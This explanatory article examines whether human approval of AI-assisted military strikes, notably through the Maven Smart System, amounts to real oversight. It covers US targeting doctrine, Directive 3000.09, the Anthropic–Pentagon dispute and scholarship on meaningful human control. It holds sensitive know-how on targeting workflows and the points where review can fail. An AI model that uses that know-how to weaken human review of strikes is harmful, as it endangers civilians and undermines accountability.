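# Human approval and real human oversight in AI-assisted military decisions

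## How a military strike is decided and where AI enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search images for possible targets, rank them and draft plans for attacking them. Most of this software consists of decision support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or plans, while a person authorises the attack. Militaries that field such systems promise that a human approves every use of force, but someone who lacks the time, information or power to evaluate a recommendation can give only nominal approval. Critics want more than approval, and usually call for "meaningful human control". Definitions of this standard vary, but they all require that a human understand, influence and answer for a use of force.

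Approval comes late in the targeting cycle, a long process that soldiers also call the kill chain. The American version is well documented because the US military publishes its doctrine.

### One target through the cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for operations that combine several military services, divides the targeting cycle into six phases: objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. Staffs repeat phases and run some at the same time. Suppose the target is a warehouse that analysts suspect holds missile parts.

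Before anyone looks at the warehouse, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in an operation, sets objectives and priorities. The commander also sets the rules for identifying targets and decides who else may validate them. Intelligence staff then point drones, satellites and listening equipment at places of interest, and analysts study the raw data. The people who plan the strike after that work less directly with the data than the analysts do.

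During target development, analysts open an electronic target folder for the suspect warehouse and fill it with intelligence, operational details and legal notes. They have to show what function the building performs for the enemy, how much the enemy's missile force depends on it and how quickly that force would recover from its loss. Once the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets. Specialists also determine aimpoints, the exact coordinates a weapon should hit.

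Target vetting, in which intelligence agencies check the accuracy of the information behind a target, might catch an error in a target folder, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional. They reason that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. The commander requests vetting when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The agencies' findings clarify how uncertain the target is but do not bind the commander. Because requests depend on doubt about the target, nobody has a reason to request vetting for a building that everyone wrongly believes is purely military.

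A board then validates the target by checking that striking the warehouse would fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Military lawyers advise the commander and staff on these points. A valid target goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are conditions on striking it, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list, which covers only places that someone has identified and entered.

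Next, weapons specialists work out which munition would do the required damage, given the target's size and hardness and the angle at which the weapon would fall. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the likely civilian deaths, injuries and loss of property. The doctrine rules out a purely numerical decision on whether that harm is acceptable. If the expected harm exceeds the limit for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

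By the time the commander decides, the warehouse is one line on a prioritised list. Staff have condensed its folder into a brief and combined the briefs into a plan, and the commander normally hears a summary of that plan. The commander can approve, reject or change the list. So for a planned strike, "a human approved the strike" usually means that a senior officer approved a list, relying on other people's checks. No general could read every folder, and the arrangement is older than the current software. Control was therefore already spread over many people before AI was introduced, and the commander's approval is only as reliable as their work.

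Orders then go to the unit that will carry out the attack. Its planners prepare the mission, and those carrying it out must confirm that the target is at the location given in its folder and that striking it still serves the plan. They can change or cancel the strike. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and may recommend another attack.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The warehouse is a deliberate target, meaning that staff selected and reviewed it in advance. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. Human reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have computer-vision software compare older and newer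 satellite images pixel by pixel. Most of Albergotti's sources are unnamed, and they describe common practice rather than what reviewers did on a given day. His article is about the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, in which the checks failed.

Dynamic targets appear during operations, normally within the current 24-hour period. For example, a missile launcher may drive out of a tunnel, or a known target may unexpectedly come within reach. Staff take such targets through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour as in deliberate targeting, but allow staff to describe the target in less detail before the attack. For some targets, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, the commander may accept a higher risk in advance so that units can act at once.

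Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap in practice. Planners may prepare an attack on an "on-call" target well ahead and carry it out dynamically when the target appears. The distinction still matters for oversight because errors can arise differently in each. A folder on a deliberate target can be thorough but out of date. Information about a dynamic target is recent, but there is less of it and less time to question it.

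### What the Maven Smart System does

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to cope with drone video. Intelligence analysts at the time commonly spent sixteen-hour days watching feeds for small anomalies, according to *Written Statement for the Record*, the testimony that Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave to a House subcommittee. Maven's engineers built models that picked out objects in the video and alerted the analyst. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, use the term "intention creep" for what followed, as operators experimented with the video analysis tool until it became a tool for targeting.

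The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the platform that came out of the project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the system's functions, which fall at different points of the cycle.

During collection, image-recognition models label objects in satellite pictures and live drone video. A possible target appears in a yellow box on the operator's screen, and a human is supposed to confirm the label. The platform also combines data from many sources on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Analysts had previously carried printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

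Language models, which were added later, let an analyst question the data in ordinary language and work through uploaded documents. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, says they find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. Some of what the public has seen of these tools comes from Palantir's own demonstrations, and at least one, from 2023, showed planned features.

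Later in the cycle, Albergotti reports, the software can suggest targets and help staff rank them. It also matches weapons to targets. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, and the platform lists the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel involved for each. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

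These functions change the job of the people involved. An analyst who once built up a picture piece by piece now receives it complete and has to look for faults. Checking takes a different skill and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

The platform saves labour. CSIS quotes an assessment of US 18th Airborne Corps exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS quotes no error rate for either cell. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran that began in February 2026 (the Pentagon's Operation Epic Fury), and had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also made the more modest claim that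 the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours.

"Days into seconds" most plausibly describes the time from detecting an object to having a proposed way of attacking it. It cannot describe the whole cycle, since validation boards take longer than seconds to meet and many of the deliberate targets had been on file for years. Getting from detection to proposal used to involve eight or nine separate systems, by Stanley's count in a March 2026 talk, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand. Neither Stanley nor CSIS describes faster vetting. The closest either comes to describing quicker legal review of targets is Stanley's mention of AI agents, on a different platform, that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers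 no measurement of either. If software greatly increases the number of proposals and the checks stay as slow as before, a backlog will build up for the people doing the checks.

About 50,000 people used the Maven Smart System in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Every US combatant command had it by March, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief credited it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems. NATO allies use it too, and *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported at the end of November that Poland had signed a contract for it.

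On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. A former senior defence official, interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), saw a larger issue in the difference between a platform that generates targets for humans to review and one that forces use to do the targeting. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network.) That difference is already small in the demonstrations CSIS describes, where the order to strike is on the same screen as the suggestion.

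The model an operator relies on can also change while the display stays much the same. Anthropic's Claude powered the language tools until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. DefenseScoop has reported that the department was poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October. An operator who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to learn this again for its replacement.

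### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Maven is a decision support system, so it makes recommendations and people decide whether to authorise them, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two kinds of system. Autonomous weapons are used only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, against types of target that humans chose beforehand. Decision support systems are used in much more of the cycle, from nominating targets to assessing damage, although using them to set a campaign's overall goals remains mostly an aspiration. They can describe a situation, predict what may happen or recommend an action.

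An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system harms nobody until a human accepts it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safety measures for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. The argument that decision support systems are safer than autonomous weapons depends on users being able to do this.

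Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the human's position in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until that person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person stops it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. The human's position can change with the system's mode. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. An operator who supervises auto-fire and can halt it is on the loop.

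Terms such as "in the loop" describe who has the authority to act, but not how much that person understood. An officer is in the loop whether they read the warehouse's folder for an hour before approving the strike or approve it as the fortieth proposal of their shift.

### Boyd's cycle and the value of speed

Much of the desire for faster targeting goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In briefings from the 1970s onwards, Boyd described combat as a contest between two sides that each repeatedly observe, orient themselves, decide and act. The side that completes this cycle faster changes the situation before the other has finished responding to the last change, so the slower side keeps acting on outdated information and grows more confused. Strategists extended the idea from dogfights to whole armies, and it survives in the Pentagon's phrase "decision advantage",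 which appears in both Feinberg's memo and Stanley's testimony.

Boyd's theory supports speed alone less than its popular version does. He put most weight on orienting, the stage at which people use experience and new information to make sense of what they observe, because it steers every other stage. If a staff has the wrong picture, going through the cycle faster only makes it act wrongly sooner. A system like Maven now does much of the orienting, since a map that already has labels and rankings on it is an interpretation of the data. One intended benefit, according to Blanchard and Bruun, is that software takes over the drudgery and leaves people freer to think. Cukor's 97 percent suggests how much time could be saved, which commanders could use for judgement or for more strikes.

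If the warehouse described earlier stores grain and a model has mislabelled the lorries outside it as missile carriers, everyone involved in the strike can do their own task properly and still pass the mistake along. The analyst who confirms the label has the image on the screen, but the validation board has a folder about a missile store. The weapons specialists calculate the damage to a missile store, and the people who estimate civilian harm count those likely to be near one. The commander hears a summary in which it is one target among hundreds, and the crew may see a roof. At which of these steps can a person still notice that the recommendation is wrong?

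## The view that a final human decision keeps control

The US military holds that a person makes the final decision and can still refuse. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the war against Iran as head of US Central Command, said in a video on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot, while AI tools "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds", DefenseScoop reported. At a Pentagon briefing in April he added that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

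Cooper credited the software with speeding up "processes", such as sifting data, and said people make the decisions. He also wanted those decisions to come sooner, since he praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He did not claim that anyone approves a strike in seconds, or say how long approval takes, what approvers see or how often they refuse.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

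The written policy closest to Cooper's promise is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The phrase dates from the directive's first version, in 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted in an annotated copy that the 2023 revision kept the phrase, and that American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it.

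The directive does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government explained in a 2018 paper that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Judgement in this sense means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to control it by hand. An officer who switches on a ship's missile defences before an attack could meet the standard without approving any single interception.

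Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive settles what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. Some flexibility is hard to avoid, because a crew under missile attack has only seconds to respond, and a rule written for striking a suspect warehouse could get them killed. But a flexible standard doesn't restrain anyone until someone specifies what it requires for a particular system, and the directive offers no scale for doing that.

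Its engineering rules are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator.

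The right to audit the data would help someone reviewing the warehouse more than any other rule, but the directive probably does not give them that right. The Department of Defense excluded systems "that are not weapon systems", and a platform like Maven does not fire weapons itself. The boundary is awkward because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software identifies possible targets, cues them to an operator or ranks the ones selected. The directive therefore covers ranking software inside a weapon, but probably not the same software on a separate platform that sends its results to the weapon's crew. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

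Even if the directive covered Maven, the system would not face the Pentagon's toughest review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons need neither set of approvals. A system therefore avoids this review if an operator selects its targets, and the directive sets no minimum for how long or how carefully the operator must look at them.

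In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what the Pentagon would do if the new text shortened testing or limited human judgement. Vincent (2026) reported that he also asked about targeting recommendations from decision support systems. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new directive had been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine.

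British and NATO policies use much the same vocabulary. JSP 936 (2024), the British military's rules for AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", as quoted in The Cove, an Australian Army journal. A broader British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, uses the critics' phrase, promising "meaningful human control", but explains it with the American adjective, as "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They apply to AI in defence generally, so they cover decision support more clearly than Directive 3000.09 does. But an officer could not learn from any of these phrases what to check before approving a strike.

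### Trusting a staff and trusting software

Commanders approved work they could not redo long before they had AI. In the Iraq war of 2003, some 2,000 people supported the targeting cell, and a general could not re-examine their photographs or retranslate their intercepts. Few people would call the general's approval nominal for that reason alone, since ministers and judges rely on specialists in the same way. On this view, if a commander may trust an analyst at the end of a sixteen-hour shift, the commander may also trust a well-tested model.

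The software has some advantages over a human analyst. Testers can run a model on thousands of images whose contents they already know, and measure how often it fails on each type of target, in each kind of terrain and weather. Hardly any analysts are tested this way. A commander with those results could have better grounds for trusting the model than for trusting a newly arrived captain.

However, accuracy is only part of why commanders trust their staff. A commander can ask an analyst how she knows that the lorries outside a warehouse are missile carriers, and notice if she hesitates. She may mention, without being asked, that the lorries leave loaded with sacks. She can also object to an order, and her superiors can discipline her for carelessness. A confidence score on a screen offers much less. A language model can add a fluent explanation, but it may not be the model that labelled the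 lorries.

Human errors are also more varied than a model's. Suppose two analysts each miss one mistake in ten. If their misses are independent, one mistake in a hundred gets past both. If both start from the same wrong label and overlook the same things, close to one in ten may still get past them. A fault in a widely used model can recur at every warehouse with similar lorries outside, and adding reviewers who all look at the same screen does little to catch it.

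The comparison with a staff also depends on the staff still being there. In US exercises, Maven let about 20 people match the much larger operation of 2003. That leaves far fewer people who might notice something odd before the list reaches the commander.

The number of proposed targets also matters. If a team proposes ten targets a day and gets one in twenty wrong, it makes one error every two days. Software with half that error rate that proposes two hundred targets a day makes five errors a day. The software is better by the usual measure, but the reviewer has ten times as many errors to catch.

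The argument from delegation therefore holds only if the commander has test results that fit the current war, at least one check that does not depend on the same model, and no more proposals than the reviewers can handle. The Pentagon requires realistic testing of weapons, but Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover decision support, so testing there depends on other rules, and compliance with those is uneven. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The surveyed projects included target recognition.

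### Time, accountability and the cost of delay

Faster analysis could give people more time to think. If a staff has six hours to decide on a target and spends five of them assembling information, software that does this in minutes leaves nearly six hours for weighing it. That might improve decisions more than any new oversight rule would, but only if the commander keeps the original deadline. If the commander uses the five hours to strike before the enemy can react, as Cooper's remark suggests, the reviewers gain no time.

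A named approver also gives investigators someone to question. An officer, unlike a program, can be court-martialed, and one who expects questions has a reason to check. Trump's memorandum attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". But the prospect of blame improves checking only if the officer is able to check. An officer who would face trial for bombing a grain store still cannot identify one from a summary that lists it as a missile store. Accountability works better when it also reaches the senior commanders who decided how many people would review targets, how fast they would work and which targets would go to vetting.

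The argument about delay is the hardest to dismiss, but urgency justifies quick approval only for some targets, not for every target in a campaign. A missile launcher that has just left its tunnel may fire within minutes, so extra checks could lead to deaths. Directive 3000.09 makes some allowance for such emergencies. It exempts supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, provided that they engage only materiel (equipment rather than people). Another day spent checking a warehouse that has been in a database for ten years, however, will rarely lead to a death.

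### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, argued publicly over how the military could use AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its officials to write "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, in a memo quoted by the think tank AEI. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a later court opinion that gives the date of the meeting.

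Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. He accepted the military's use of Claude in intelligence analysis and operational planning, and he called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. He objected to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that these too might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise critical judgement as trained troops do.

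Earlier on 26 February, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He said it wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", and called this "a simple, common-sense request" that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising military operations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The Pentagon's demand reflects a serious concern, because commanders cannot rely on a tool in their plans if its supplier may dispute a use halfway through a war. Trump's memorandum later made this concern policy by directing agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system troops depend on. Anthropic said that it had never objected to a particular operation and that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. Commanders can also plan more easily for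 a limit that both parties know when they sign than for an objection during an operation.

Hegseth did not accept the exceptions, and on 27 February he announced that he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said that the government had historically reserved this label for US adversaries and had never publicly applied it to an American company. The Pentagon formalized the designation on 3 March and three days later ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. By then the war with Iran had begun. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition.

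Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, Press Rundown reported. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had ample support for finding that Claude's continued use posed a security risk. The court was applying a law on procurement security, so its ruling did not settle how much human control a weapon needs.

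Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observed that people in the wider debate do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Anthropic and the Pentagon nevertheless set nearly the same limit. Amodei considered a use unacceptable if no human remained in the loop. Parnell said that the department did not want to go that far, and two weeks later Cooper defended the use of AI in Iran by pointing to the humans who made the final decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could hold the military to this limit by contract. The Pentagon also kept the freedom to exceed it later, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

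Amodei's argument about reliability applies beyond the use he refused. If a model makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, it will also make mistakes when it helps staff choose them, and only the people who review its work can keep those mistakes from leading to a strike. Amodei's statement set no requirement for how thorough that review had to be, and neither did the phrase "all lawful purposes".

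## The view that hurried approval is control in name only

Many lawyers, philosophers and campaigners think the thoroughness of a review matters more than who gives the order. In their view, an officer who has no chance to examine a recommendation adds little more than a signature. They usually demand "meaningful human control", an idea that began in the debate over autonomous weapons.

### From autonomous weapons to decision support

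The British disarmament group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into diplomacy in 2013 and 2014, as governments were starting to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. As an example of control that was not meaningful, it described a person who "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and knew nothing else. DiNapoli (2026) quotes the example in *The End of the Loop*. That person is in the loop, since the weapon does not fire until they press the button. Article 36 therefore objected from the start to empty approvals as well as to weapons that need no approval.

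The diplomats nonetheless limited their formal agenda to autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze explains in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) that they left out decision support because, in theory, humans still make the decisions. According to Dorsey's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), people also tended to regard errors in such software as non-critical, on the disputed assumption that a human reviewer could correct them.

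States have never agreed on a definition of meaningful human control, and the four proposals DiNapoli compares differ in strictness. The strictest, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2014, would require a commander to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm, and a way to halt the attack quickly. A year later CNAS asked for informed, conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, a well-tested weapon and trained operators. Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) placed more emphasis on predictable technology. All except CNAS also required that a human be able to intervene.

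With decision support, an officer automatically has the power to intervene, since doing nothing stops the strike. The other parts of these definitions concern time, information and understanding, which a hurried officer is likely to lack.

### Why being in the loop is not enough

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop describing humans as "in" or "on" the loop and adopt meaningful human control for all AI used in targeting. One of his complaints is that people can choose which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. Similarly, an officer who approves a list of targets is in the loop for the strikes, but may have had no part in the earlier process in which a model labelled the lorries outside a warehouse.

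The term also sets no minimum for what the human does. DiNapoli observes that it applies whether the person is awake or asleep at the switch. He cites three legal scholars, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who counted nine roles that a human in the loop may play. Some humans are there to correct errors, while others are there to take the blame or as a "warm body" whose job someone wanted to preserve, and all of them count as in the loop. So even if Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans are always in the loop is true of every strike in Iran, it doesn't show how well anyone reviewed the targets.

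DiNapoli's third complaint is that focusing on the operator draws attention away from the people who designed the system. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Navy investigators blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. An officer who approves a bad target on a confusing screen could likewise be blamed for an error that the design made more likely.

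He also objects that the metaphor describes people by their position relative to the machine, when the machine should be subordinate to them. This is his weakest objection, since a poor metaphor need not produce poor oversight. The lack of any minimum level of review is more harmful, because an armed force can keep its promise while reducing the review behind it.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of what the minimum should be. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a person in the street needs help, recognise this as a reason to go outside, and still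 be unable to do so, which fails the first condition. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second, because their way of deciding is not their own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both ideas to people and machines working together. Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Part of this is factual. Suppose a military unit uses some method to find out whether children are at a target. The method tracks the facts if two statements hold:

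- If children were there, the method would lead the unit to believe that they were.
- If no children were there, the method would not lead the unit to believe that they were.

The system's behaviour must also change with those beliefs. If the presence of children is a reason to hold fire, the attack has to stop.

Both statements concern what would happen if the facts were different, so a run of correct answers does not establish them. The philosophers illustrate this with a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because it had learned to detect snow, and most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

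The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An organisation can fail this test even when different people meet each half of it. For example, programmers may know the software's weaknesses but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the software. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the motive to prevent a mistake.

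Neither condition guarantees a good decision. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and is guilty for that reason.

### An approval given in seconds

Suppose that a model has mistaken a grain store for a missile store, and an officer has a few seconds to read a one-line summary of the target. The officer approves it, just as they would if the building did hold missiles, because the summary is the same in both cases. The approval therefore depends on the summary and not on what is in the building. A quick look can catch only the mistakes that show in the summary, such as a target with "hospital" in its name.

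The system as a whole can still respond to the right facts if the model and the earlier checks distinguish grain stores from missile stores reliably enough. The officer's approval is then unnecessary rather than harmful, and the safeguard is the model and the earlier checks. An armed force that relies on them should be able to show how well they work, and should not present the officer's approval as the safeguard.

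Tracing is easier for a hurried officer to satisfy, because the understanding it requires can come before the review. An officer who learned in training which vehicles the model confuses brings that knowledge to even a short review. Philosophers often use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, an officer who agreed to approve forty targets an hour with unfamiliar software may be responsible for agreeing, and the commander may be responsible for setting that pace. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. They also accept that a person can be in control without acting close to the moment of attack.

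Someone who approves quickly may still be unable to explain the decision. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, extends the account to decision support systems, including Maven. He borrows the case of Herbert, a fictional hiring manager who rejects an applicant because an accredited system recommended it. Herbert doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women. He can explain why he trusted the software but not why it recommended rejecting her, so he only passes on its recommendation. An officer who can say only that the system flagged the warehouse is in the same position. A court-martial could punish that officer without learning why anyone thought the building held missiles.

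### An extended standard

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, rewrite the requirement for decision support. They model it on the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which they read as requiring that people be able to judge whether a weapon's operation is confined to legitimate targets, and to step in if it is not. With decision support, the main danger is that the software distorts what people believe, so they require that decision-makers be in a position to assess whether the system's picture of the situation is correct, form a considered judgement of its recommendation, evaluate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter its advice.

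Some proponents of this view give humans three roles in the use of force: catching failures, bearing responsibility and acting as moral agents. They consider the first, which they call the fail-safe role, especially important for decision support. Tests can show that a model is right 95 per cent of the time, but not which of today's recommendations are wrong, so someone has to find the errors. If reviewers have too little time to do this, whether because of an enemy missile or because their own superiors set the pace, their approval is "a procedural façade of control".

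Amoroso and colleagues also describe a pressure to approve that extra time would not remove. An officer who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame personally, but can blame the software after accepting a bad recommendation. Even an officer with doubts therefore has a reason to approve.

Anna Nadibaidze and Ingvild Bode, who worked together on the AutoNorms project at the University of Southern Denmark, approach the same problem through human agency. Nadibaidze defines this as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects in context, to make decisions, and to act on them in a way that preserves responsibility. The head of the US agency that runs Project Maven has called the platform a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Nadibaidze responds that a human's presence does not guarantee much human judgement. Too much or too little trust in the software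 can undermine that judgement, as can targeting rules that reward quantity. She therefore studies people, software and institutions together. Her concern is how armed forces use decision support systems, which she does not regard as inherently unlawful.

### Civilian harm as a number

Some parts of a review are hard to speed up because they involve no calculation. The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Dorsey argues that AI tools encourage commanders to treat this judgement as arithmetic. Her main example, which predates the current software, is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" used by the United States and some of its allies. This is a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval.

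Dorsey fears that staff come to treat any strike below a cutoff of this kind as acceptable, when the cutoff is only supposed to determine who decides. Suppose the cutoff is five deaths and the estimate is four. Four deaths might be defensible if the strike destroys missiles about to hit a city, and indefensible if it destroys a store of spare tyres, but both strikes fall below the cutoff. If the target is a warehouse holding grain, the estimate may be accurate, but there is no military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

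Software can produce such estimates faster and for many more targets. Dorsey expects a commander who sees a figure early to stay close to it even when new information supports a different one, which psychologists call anchoring. She also expects commanders who repeatedly accept the software's figures to lose the skill of making the judgement themselves. Kozlovski's work suggests that some values have no common unit, so a program that combines them into one score has to invent their relative weights. He adds that where the reasons do not favor one option, users may feel unable to contest the software's output.

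Dorsey acknowledges that these tools can also help protect civilians. Her predictions about anchoring and lost skill come from research on people in general, and she presents no measurements of these effects in commanders. Written estimates also have an advantage, because investigators can compare them with the actual deaths, which they cannot do with an unrecorded intuition. The danger she identifies arises when the number replaces judgement, and a reviewer with little time has little other information to rely on.

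### What a real review needs

The United Nations held exchanges on military AI in June 2026, outside the talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's briefing for them, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), backed a campaign's demand that the speed and scale of military systems stay within "the cognitive capacities of users". The campaign also wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist. Scale matters because a time limit for each target means little without a count of the targets. Four officers working eight hours each have less than ten minutes for each of 200 proposed targets. The unit can lengthen that time by adding reviewers or proposing fewer targets, but faster target-finding software shortens it.

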